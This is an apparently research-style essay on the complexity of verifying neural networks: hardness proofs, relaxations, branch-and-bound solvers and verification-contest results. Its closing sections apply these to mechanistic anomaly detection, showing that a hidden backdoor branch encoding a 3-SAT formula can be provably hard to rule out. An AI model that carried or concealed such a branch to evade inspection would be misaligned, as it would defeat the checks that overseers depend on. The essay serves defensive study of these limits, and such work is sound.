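- If there is no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance.

A million steps take a million marks to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short binary instance can describe a very long run. The binary and unlimited results do not depend on P differing from NP. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

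The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with a tape. One coordinate stores the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another stores the machine's internal state and the tape to the right. The third is working space. The fourth starts at zero and rises permanently if the simulation encounters an invalid digit or state. The network cannot instead convert every input into a valid tape first, because any continuous function from a box to the set of valid encodings is constant. The simulation also has to be exact, because each move of the tape multiplies errors by 4, making them about 10³⁰ times as large after 50 moves.

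### Approximate answers

Robustness is usually measured by the smallest change to an input that alters the network's label, and an estimate within a modest factor would be useful. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by Weng and colleagues, shows that even a certified approximation is hard to find. The proof is a reduction from set cover, which asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. A simple algorithm approximates set cover within a logarithmic factor, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues note that the hardness result for networks with one output assumes an unlimited number of layers.

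Froese and colleagues showed that approximating a network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Suppose it is NP-hard to decide whether the maximum is zero or positive. An estimate within a factor of a million must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it is at least as hard. The theorem is strong, but its notion of approximation is rather strict, since an engineer might treat a maximum of 0.000001 as zero.

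Additive errors are closer to what an engineer would want, but hardness results exist for them too. These results rest on a theorem about formulas whose clauses each have three different variables. A random assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so some assignment makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment makes much more than 7/8 of the clauses true.

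Bournez and colleagues transfer this gap to networks of width 4 whose minimum output reflects the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the minimum is zero in one case and almost 125 or more in the other. An algorithm that always found the minimum to within 60 could tell these cases apart, so it cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP. For repeatedly run networks, they show that estimating the worst output to within any error below 1/4 is as hard as solving their exact problem, even when that problem is undecidable.

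Another approach is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. If the output is 3 below a threshold and the constant is 10, no input change smaller than 0.3 can push the output over the threshold. But Froese and colleagues proved that computing this constant is NP-hard with one hidden layer, for all the usual distance measures. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard.

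### Random noise in the weights

Hard instances might depend on weights with exact values, as they do in the reductions. If so, a little random noise would make those instances easy, and real networks, whose weights come from a noisy training process, might be easy to verify. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise perturbs it, and the running time is averaged over the noise only. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its bad worst-case running time.

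Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to verification and got a negative result. An adversary chooses weights between −1 and 1, and each weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Clipping and rounding then keep the numbers bounded and exact. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time under this noise for every network the adversary could choose, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

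The proof uses the network with four ReLUs per clause. Its maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. With m clauses, the maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most m/3 − m/30 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

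The noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least this margin. A change in one parameter moves the output by at most twice that change, and the influences of all the parameters add up to at most 23m. The noise on a parameter has an average size of about 0.0004, so the total shift averages at most about 0.009m, which is roughly half the margin for a formula of any size. Because the total is a sum of many independent contributions, it rarely rises far above its average, and the noisy network keeps the original answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, the chance of a different answer is below 0.04%.

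An ordinary reduction would fail under this noise. If an unsatisfiable formula had only one unavoidable false clause, the margin would stay at 1/6 as the formula grew, while the possible shift would keep increasing. Soltanalian illustrated the difference with up to 128 copies of a network for eight clauses. The noise level at which the bound guaranteed the answer half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every copy had a false clause, but fell to 0.0000085 for 128 copies when only one did.

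To solve 3-SAT with the hypothetical verifier, we build the network, add the noise ourselves and run the verifier for at most 100 times its expected running time. This can fail if the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time or our random numbers are slightly inaccurate. The total probability of failure is below 1/3, as BPP requires.

The theorem still concerns the worst network an adversary could choose. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and training may well produce margins or structure that a verifier can exploit. The result rules out noise in the weights as a sufficient explanation for fast verification.

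### Other activations and transformers

Changing the activation can make exact verification harder. A ReLU network can be proved unsafe with an input made of short fractions, but such an input may not exist for other activations. For example, if a neuron can square its input, the only violating input might be √2, which is irrational. For some activations of this kind, Bournez and colleagues cite hardness results for ∃ℝ, a class of problems about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. ∃ℝ contains every problem in NP, and researchers suspect that it also contains problems outside NP.

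Common smooth activations, such as tanh and the sigmoid, involve exponentials. Nobody has proved that a general algorithm exists for answering exact questions about networks that use them. The known positive result relies on an unproved conjecture in number theory.

Allowing a small tolerance removes this difficulty, but the problem remains NP-hard. Bournez and colleagues consider instances where the output either comes within δ of the forbidden region or always stays more than 2δ away. Distinguishing these two cases is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and many other activations. Four of the six neurons approximate the width-4 ReLU network's stored values, and the other two approximate the ReLU itself.

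Recurrent networks process input sequences of any length and keep some memory between steps. As with the iterated networks above, unlimited running time leads to undecidability. Bollig covers one such result, that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network accepts at least one input.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine feed-forward layers with attention layers, which mix information from different positions in a text. A transformer with ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation becomes a ReLU network when its attention outputs are set to zero, so exact verification of such transformers is at least NP-hard. The tolerance theorem does not cover attention or softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, and Bournez and colleagues leave that extension open. Language models also feed their own output back in as they generate text, so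 limits on the number of steps may matter for transformers too, but the theorem about iterated ReLU networks does not establish this.

### Restrictions that make verification fast

Linear activations make verification trivial. Composing linear layers gives another linear function, so a network of any depth computes b + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. To maximise it over a box, we set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise. However, such a network cannot compute any nonlinear function, even one as simple as |x₁ − x₂|, which takes just two ReLUs.

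A ReLU network can come close to this if most of its neurons stay on or stay off across all the inputs of interest. A neuron is unstable if its weighted sum is positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others. Stable neurons are linear over the allowed inputs, so once we know which neurons are stable, the k unstable ones leave at most 2ᵏ on-off patterns to check, however many neurons the network has in total. The network is linear within each pattern, so each can be checked with a linear program. Twenty unstable neurons give at most about a million linear programs, and each further unstable neuron doubles that limit.

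Finding out which neurons are stable can itself be a hard verification problem in a deep network, but simple bounds often identify many of them. The running time depends on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided. Bournez and colleagues say that the number of unstable neurons governs how complete solvers perform in practice, and call for a closer analysis of it. A smaller box often helps, because fewer folds pass through it. An adversary can prevent this by making every fold pass through the centre of the box, as the scaling argument at the start of this section shows.

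Verification also takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers are both fixed. Such networks can still compute complicated functions, and the restriction suits controllers with two or three sensors. It excludes most image classifiers, since even a 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs.

Monotone networks are the easiest nonlinear case. If every weight is zero or positive, increasing an input never lowers the output, so the maximum over a box is at the corner where every input is largest. Running the network once at that corner shows whether the output exceeds the threshold anywhere in the box. However, such a network can only compute functions that never decrease. Sums and ReLUs with non-negative weights also always produce convex functions, so the network cannot compute min(x₁, x₂), which never decreases but is not convex. Networks with some negative weights can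 also be monotone, but checking this is itself a verification problem.

This depends on the allowed inputs forming a box. Suppose instead that every input xᵢ has a partner yᵢ and the allowed inputs satisfy xᵢ + yᵢ = 1. Raising xᵢ then lowers yᵢ, so no allowed point maximises every input at once. Since xᵢ − xⱼ equals xᵢ + yⱼ − 1, a network with non-negative weights can compute the sum of distances |xᵢ − xⱼ| from the max-cut reduction, which is NP-hard to maximise.

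Input-convex networks are a broader class, in which the first layer's weights can take any value but all later weights are non-negative. Linear programming finds their minimum over a box, so it is easy to check that the output never falls below a limit. Checking that it never exceeds a limit is hard, since the original max-cut network belongs to this class. Froese and colleagues add that the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network takes polynomial time to compute if we measure distance by adding up the changes in all coordinates.

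The table lists the main cases. Except where it mentions estimates, the complexity is that of deciding whether a violation exists.

| Restriction or tolerance | Complexity | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any input set containing a ball, one hidden layer | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| d inputs, h hidden layers of at most n neurons | About n^(hd) linear programs; an exponent growing with d is unavoidable under the exponential time hypothesis | Froese and colleagues |
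| One input, width 4 | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| One input, width 2 or 3 | Open | Bournez and colleagues |
| One input, width 1 | Polynomial | Bournez and colleagues |
| Width 4, run repeatedly | NP-complete, NEXP-complete or undecidable, for a unary, binary or absent step limit | Bournez and colleagues |
| Estimate of the smallest adversarial change | Hard to approximate | *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* |
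| Estimate of the maximum within any factor | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise of 2⁻¹¹ on every parameter | No polynomial expected time for all base networks, unless NP is contained in BPP | Soltanalian |
| Common smooth activations, width 6, with a tolerance | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Linear activations | Polynomial | The network is one linear function |
| k neurons not known to be stable | At most 2ᵏ linear programs | One program per on-off pattern |
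| Non-negative weights, inputs in a box | One run of the network | The maximum is at the top corner |

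## How relaxations and complete solvers work around the limit

NP-hardness rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but a sound, incomplete verifier can be fast. Such verifiers usually use a relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler object whose possible outputs include all of the network's. If none of those outputs violates the property, the network satisfies it. Complete solvers also use the output bounds that relaxations provide, and split the problem into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose.

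A very small example is enough to compare these methods:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x between −1 and 1

If x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so g = x − 0 − x = 0. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so g = 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The output is therefore always 0. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.1.

### Interval bounds

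The simplest relaxation, used earlier on the two-neuron network, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both neurons output a value between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so g is at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2.

This bound is very loose because it ignores the fact that the first neuron and the last term depend on the same x.

Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(g + 1), where g is always 0 but has interval bounds of −2 and 2. The neuron's weighted sum is always 1, so it is always on, but the interval bounds put that sum between −1 and 3. The program therefore has to treat the neuron as unstable (possibly on or off), which makes the next layer's bounds even looser.

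### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps some of the relationship between a neuron's weighted sum z and its output y. Suppose we know that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The possible pairs (z, y) form a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing this line is the triangle with those three corners, given by

- y ≥ 0
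- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints are linear, so a linear program can maximise the network's output subject to them in polynomial time. Only unstable neurons need the triangle relaxation, which is loosest at z = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −lu/(u − l).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The triangle limits ReLU(x) to at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) to at least max(0, −x), so

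g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, −x) − x.

The right-hand side is 1/2 at x = 0 and falls in both directions, so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1/2. This is four times tighter than the interval bound but still too loose to prove that g stays below 0.1.

The linear program reaches 1/2 by setting x = 0 and letting the first neuron output 1/2, which a real ReLU cannot do. Running the network at x = 0 gives 0, so this point is not a witness. The verifier should therefore return "unknown", and treating every unproven network as unsafe would produce a false alarm. The relaxation cannot lead the verifier to declare an unsafe network safe, because the triangle contains every value the neuron can take.

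### Linear bound propagation

The triangle needs good values of l and u for every neuron, and finding the best ones takes two linear programs per neuron. This is too slow for networks with millions of neurons. Linear bound propagation is faster because it uses only one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

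To bound the output from above, the program works backwards through the network:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, so it repeats step 2 until only the inputs remain.
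4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

In the example, the first neuron has a positive weight and the second a negative one, so

g ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.

The maximum over the box is 1/2 + |α − 1/2|, so a slope α of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1. Setting α = 1/2 lowers the bound to 1/2, the same as the full triangle relaxation gives.

The main methods differ in how they choose the slope. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that Fast-Lin always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which is the best choice here. CROWN instead chooses the slope separately for each neuron, which usually gives better results. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives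 a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any time without losing soundness.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes these methods complete. It repeats three steps:

1. Bound the output over the current set of inputs. If the bound proves the property there, that set is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the set for a witness. If the search finds one, the network is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, split the set into two parts and treat each in the same way.

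The network is safe once every part is finished. In the example, the first bound is 1/2 and the search finds no witness, so the program splits at x = 0. On the right half, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so g = x − 0 − x = 0. The left half also gives 0, so one split completes the proof.

The split works because both neurons become stable and the linear terms cancel. Splitting improves interval bounds much less. On the right half, they still bound g only by 1, because interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated. A program that used only intervals and kept halving the pieces would need 32 pieces to prove that g stays below 0.1, and it could never reach a bound of exactly 0.

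| Method | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 |
| Intervals, after a split at x = 0 | 1 |
| Linear bounds with slope 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds with slope 1/2, or the triangle | 1/2 |
| Linear bounds or the triangle, after a split at x = 0 | 0 |

Some solvers split the range of an input, as here, which works well for networks with few inputs. For image networks, solvers usually choose an unstable neuron and consider the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. This process must end, at the latest when there is one linear program for each on-off pattern.

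The number of parts to check can double with each neuron split. If n copies of the example each have their own input and their outputs are added, the total is always 0, but the triangle relaxation only bounds it by n/2. Splitting one neuron in a copy removes only that copy's share of 1/2, so proving that the total stays below 0.1 requires a split in every copy on every branch, and the search ends with 2ⁿ parts. With 30 copies, that is about a billion. A program that detected that the copies share no inputs could check each one separately, using 60 parts in total. No such shortcut is known for the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, because their subnetworks do share inputs.

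α,β-CROWN, the most successful solver of this kind, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. A split on a neuron deep in the network does not turn the set of inputs into a smaller box, so the solver adds the split to its linear bounds as an extra condition. It also uses cutting planes, which are additional inequalities that rule out combinations of neuron states. Better bounds cannot remove the worst-case exponential cost, but they can finish many branches early.

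### The convex barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds can be, and therefore how much of this splitting better relaxations can avoid. The existing methods of this kind that are based on linear programs all fit into one framework, in which no method can prove a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron. They proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that start from the dual problem, which searches for the best combination of constraints to prove a bound.

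They then measured how good this limit is. For each image, they solved linear programs to bound every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The networks classified handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and were tiny by today's standards. One had two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

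Salman and colleagues trained that network normally on the digits and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. They wanted to know for what share of test images such a change could cause a mistake:

| Method | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Attack that searches for harmful changes | at least 10.06% |
| Exact solver, limited to an hour | between 10.16% and 13.48% |
| Best possible relaxation of separate neurons | at most 26.41% |
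| Fast linear bounds | at most 35.11% |

The best possible relaxation could not certify 26.41% of the images, although at most 13.48% were vulnerable, so it raised false alarms on at least 12.9% of all images. The gap was also large in estimates of the smallest harmful change. For normally or adversarially trained digit networks, the smallest harmful change the attack found was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxations could rule out. The true minimum could lie anywhere between the two, and this comparison used only ten images from each dataset.

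### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that replace each ReLU with the triangle or something looser. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation of single neurons, and the fast version of this relaxation beat the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. According to the same paper, finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying the network exactly.

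Another approach is to relax several neurons together. In the example, the two neurons' outputs always satisfy ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. This equation is linear, so it also holds throughout the smallest convex region containing the possible combinations of x and the two outputs. A joint relaxation therefore gives g = 0 without splitting.

Joint relaxations can still fail in deeper networks. Suppose a second layer computes the smaller of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which is always 0 because the two neurons are never active at the same time. At x = 1 the outputs are (1, 0), and at x = −1 they are (0, 1). A convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1/2, 1/2), where the smaller output is 1/2. A program that relaxes one layer at a time passes this impossible point to the second layer, so it cannot prove an upper bound below 1/2.

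*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for some ReLU networks, no layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds, even if it treats all the neurons in each layer together optimally. Relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove this limitation, which also affects networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

The paper also shows that for any function a ReLU network can compute, some network computes it and has an exact layer-by-layer joint relaxation. Relaxations that treat neurons separately cannot be exact in this way for every function. Joint relaxations also need fewer splits to reach an exact answer. But if the joint relaxation is quick to solve, rewriting an arbitrary network into the right form must be hard in the worst case, because the two steps together would verify any network.

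### Training networks that are easy to verify

The tightness of a bound depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The example network computes the constant 0. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, and even interval bounds are exact for it. A developer who controls training can therefore look for weights that are easy to verify.

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the training objective. It penalises a bound on the worst mistake within a small box around each training example, rather than only the mistake on the example itself as ordinary training does. Gradient descent can reduce this bound because it varies smoothly enough with the weights. This favours weights that make the network behave well throughout the box and let the verifier prove it. Other methods train the network so that more neurons stay either on or off throughout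 the box, which leaves a complete solver fewer neurons to split into cases.

Salman and colleagues compared training methods on the same small digit network, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1. Adversarial training, the main alternative, trains the network on harmful changes found by an attack.

| Training method | Errors on unchanged images | True errors under attack | Upper bound from the best relaxation of separate neurons |
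|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3.33% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| Certified | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% |

Certified training reduced the gap between the relaxation's upper bound on the error and the true error to less than 3 percentage points. It also made exact verification faster, so the exact solver finished within its time limit for the certified network but not for the adversarially trained one.

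Certified training lowered accuracy on unchanged images. A normally trained network of the same size made errors on 2.05% of them, about half as many as the certified one. When certified training had to protect against larger changes, the error on unchanged images rose to 15.72% for changes of up to 0.2, 39.22% for 0.3 and 67.97% for 0.4. These numbers come from a very small network and a 2018 training method, so they show the trade-off but not its current size.

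A looser bound can make a better training objective than a tighter one. Salman and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which carefully tuned training with simple interval bounds achieved the best certified accuracy then known. A loose method can work well if training finds weights that suit it. This does not help an auditor who cannot retrain the network.

### What solvers can verify in practice

The annual verification contest is the best public evidence of what these methods can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools. α,β-CROWN won and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 main-track instances (95%).

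This figure depends heavily on the choice of instances. Two text classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters, account for 1,080 of the instances, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. All but one of its 124 failures were on three sets of image classifiers. The table includes these three sets and others from the main and extended tracks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
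|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | short | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average, at most | 18 of 18 |
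| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the contest was easier to verify than transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformer benchmark, by contrast, excludes cases that basic linear bounds could prove or a strong attack could break. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances were filtered in a similar way, so the share of unsolved instances overstates how often verification fails on randomly chosen images.

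Another set tests the effect of stability directly. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances, and the next best tool solved 77.

The contest also includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Three tools solved all of them, including the 50 that are safe because their formulas are unsatisfiable. This is compatible with NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst case. Two other tools proved only 9 of these 50 safe, so performance on the same instances depends heavily on the algorithm.

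Most properties in the contest concern robustness. Others require a larger input to produce a larger estimate, an aircraft controller to give suitable advice in a certain situation, or a controlled system to remain stable.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox, which is unsound, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. These counts accept a counterexample only if it violates the property with no allowance for rounding error when the organisers run it. Allowing a rounding error of one millionth raised the counts to 437 for SobolBox, 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA, and added 19 errors from NNV and 2 from PyRAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

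Of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV called 190 safe and α,β-CROWN reported violations in 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. NNV came first on this set under the exact rule and last under the tolerant rule. For some larger networks, NNV uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains its errors here.

One set in the contest contains only unsafe networks, with violations deliberately made hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the 50 as safe and CORA reported 18, and both received points for these answers under the exact rule. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and several others, so its perfect score there is weaker evidence than it seems. But the wrong "safe" verdicts show that a tool designed to be sound may not be sound in practice.

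α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when the main track grew to 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for witnesses. A witness now has to meet the input conditions exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but other tools lose nothing for having answered "safe". The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its code shares no long history of public testing with the older solvers, which makes independent checks of its proofs more valuable.

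The largest network in the 2026 contest was still VGG-16. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 2 terabytes, while the contest's GPUs have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Larger machines would help with storage, but bounds also loosen from layer to layer, and language models have dozens of layers. The transformers in the 2025 contest had only two or three layers, and the best tool still left 37.5% of their instances unsolved.

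The text classifiers in the contest do not close this gap. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes 30 of these numbers as input. α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the 1,080 instances, but each violation is a point in a 30-dimensional box and may not correspond to any sentence that somebody could write.

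### The missing specification

Even a verifier fast enough for a language model would need a property to verify. The properties used in verification contests constrain only a network's inputs and outputs, so no property of this kind can distinguish a safe diamond from tampered cameras in Christiano's example.

A certificate for mechanistic anomaly detection would have to establish three things:

- which reasons account for the network's behaviour on the training data
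- what has to be true of the network's internal values for one of these reasons to apply
- that this condition holds for the new input and accounts for its output

The second item is the hardest to write down, as the example network shows. Suppose all the training inputs are positive. On these inputs, the output is 0 because the first neuron cancels −x. At x = −0.5, the output is still 0, but the second neuron cancels −x instead. We could define a mechanism as the pattern of neurons that are on and off, and flag −0.5 as an anomaly. Checking an input this way takes only one run of the network.

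This definition is precise but far too strict for larger networks. If 100 neurons each switch on independently for half of all inputs, there are about 10³⁰ patterns. A million training examples would cover almost none of them, so the detector would flag almost every new input. If we instead define a mechanism by the output alone, the detector never flags a familiar-looking output. A useful definition has to lie between these two and group patterns that represent the same reason.

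Contest organisers face a milder version of the problem when a property concerns what an image shows. One set contains networks that generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance. No formula defines "a car ten metres away", so the proposers attach a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then checks that the estimate matches the requested distance. Three tools solved all 21 instances in 2025. Their proofs establish this match, but both networks could be wrong about the distance. Using a second network to judge whether the diamond is safe would have the same weakness, since a good enough fake might cause both networks to err.

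Better specification languages help only in part. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest's new format can describe several networks, or several runs of the same network, in one property. A researcher could therefore write a formula comparing a network's internal values for a new input with those for a training example, if the network exposes these values as outputs. The researcher would still have to decide which differences matter.

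The missing specification is therefore a separate obstacle from running time. If P equalled NP, verifying any given formula about a ReLU network would be fast in theory, but we would still not know which formula means "for the normal reason". If somebody found a suitable formula about internal values, checking it on one input might take a single run of the network, but proving that no dangerous input satisfies it could still require an exponential search.

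## Which anomaly detection tasks inherit the hardness

Verification is NP-hard, and detecting unusual reasoning sounds at least as ambitious, so it is tempting to conclude that anomaly detection is intractable too. This follows for a given detection task only if a fast algorithm for that task would also solve SAT quickly. Discussions of anomaly detection often run together three demands, for which the answer differs:

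- a guarantee before deployment that no input will activate an anomalous mechanism
- a verdict on a whole model, such as whether it contains a backdoor
- a verdict on one input at run time

One small network is enough to compare the tasks. This illustration follows from the definitions and the 3-SAT encoding. It is not a published theorem about anomaly detection, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves several theorems using a very similar component.

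### A network with a second branch

Suppose a network predicts whether a camera will show a diamond. Its input s is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. Another n inputs, written x, describe the rest of the scene. Ordinarily the network just outputs s, but it also has a second branch. This branch consists of Soltanalian's network g for a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, followed by one more neuron:

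b(x) = 6 × ReLU(g(x) − (m − 1/2)/3)

The threshold is the one from the hardness proof. Satisfying assignments exceed it by 1/6 and all other assignments fall below it, so b(x) is 1 for the former and 0 for the latter. The final layer computes

N(s, x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s − b(x)).

| Diamond in the vault (s) | Branch (b) | Output | Reason for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The diamond is there |
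| 0 | 0 | 0 | The diamond is missing |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The branch fired |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Either would have been enough |

If the branch fires when the diamond is missing, the network makes its usual prediction for an abnormal reason, which is a mechanistic anomaly. If the branch fires when the diamond is present, whether the output still counts as normal depends on how we define "mechanism".

Since rounding never lowers g, a fractional input can activate the branch only if it rounds to a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, b is zero throughout the box and the network always outputs s.

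### Ruling out the branch in advance

An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether some input fires the branch could also decide 3-SAT quickly. The advance guarantee therefore inherits the hardness of verification. Deciding whether the branch can fire is NP-hard, and confirming that it never fires is coNP-hard.

The question would be just as hard even if the network were perfectly transparent and a developer knew which neurons form the branch, which formula they encode and what it would mean for the branch to fire. Random testing does not help either, because the branch may fire on only one of an enormous number of assignments.

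Wurm uses the branch ReLU(M(x) − (m − 1)), where M counts the satisfied clauses. This branch is zero everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Comparing it with a network that always outputs zero therefore shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete. The same branch shows that checking non-interference, an old security property requiring that the secret part of an input never affect the output, is also coNP-complete. If x is the secret part of the vault network's input, non-interference means that the prediction depends only on whether the diamond is there.

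### Counting and describing the inputs that fire it

A developer might also want to know how many inputs fire the branch. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting an instance's short, quickly checkable proofs. For SAT, this means counting the satisfying assignments. The count shows whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as deciding, and it can be much harder. If every clause has two literals, deciding whether the formula is satisfiable takes polynomial time, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in #P.

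Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that a yes-or-no verifier cannot rank two networks that both have violations, but a count of the violations can. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the method splits the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. For a toy network with two inputs, it finds violations at 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points (87.7%). The method soon becomes too slow for larger networks, so they also offer a randomised one whose bounds on the count hold with a stated probability.

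Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete by matching them one to one with satisfying assignments in the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange later found that this reduction also accepts fractional inputs, which would break the match on a fine grid. The conclusion still holds, because the zero-one inputs that fire the branch in the vault network are exactly the satisfying assignments. Bournez and colleagues show that counting is #P-complete even for networks of width 3. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the hardness result to recurrent networks and to measuring the volume of unsafe inputs.

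Describing all the inputs that fire the branch can be easy but useless. "Every assignment that satisfies this formula" is short and correct, but it doesn't show whether any such assignment exists. Producing a description that let us quickly find an example, or see that there is none, would be as hard as solving SAT.

### A verdict on the whole model

A buyer may only want to know whether a model has a backdoor. If that means some input fires the branch, the problem is the same as before. If it means the model contains such a branch at all, inspecting the weights might answer it quickly, but the inspector would also reject networks whose formula is unsatisfiable, even though these never misbehave.

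Research on image classifiers often uses a stronger definition, in which a trigger is a small patch of pixels that forces a chosen label whatever the rest of the image shows. Testing even one candidate patch is a verification problem, because it requires checking that the network gives that label for every image containing the patch. Finding a trigger also requires searching over possible patches.

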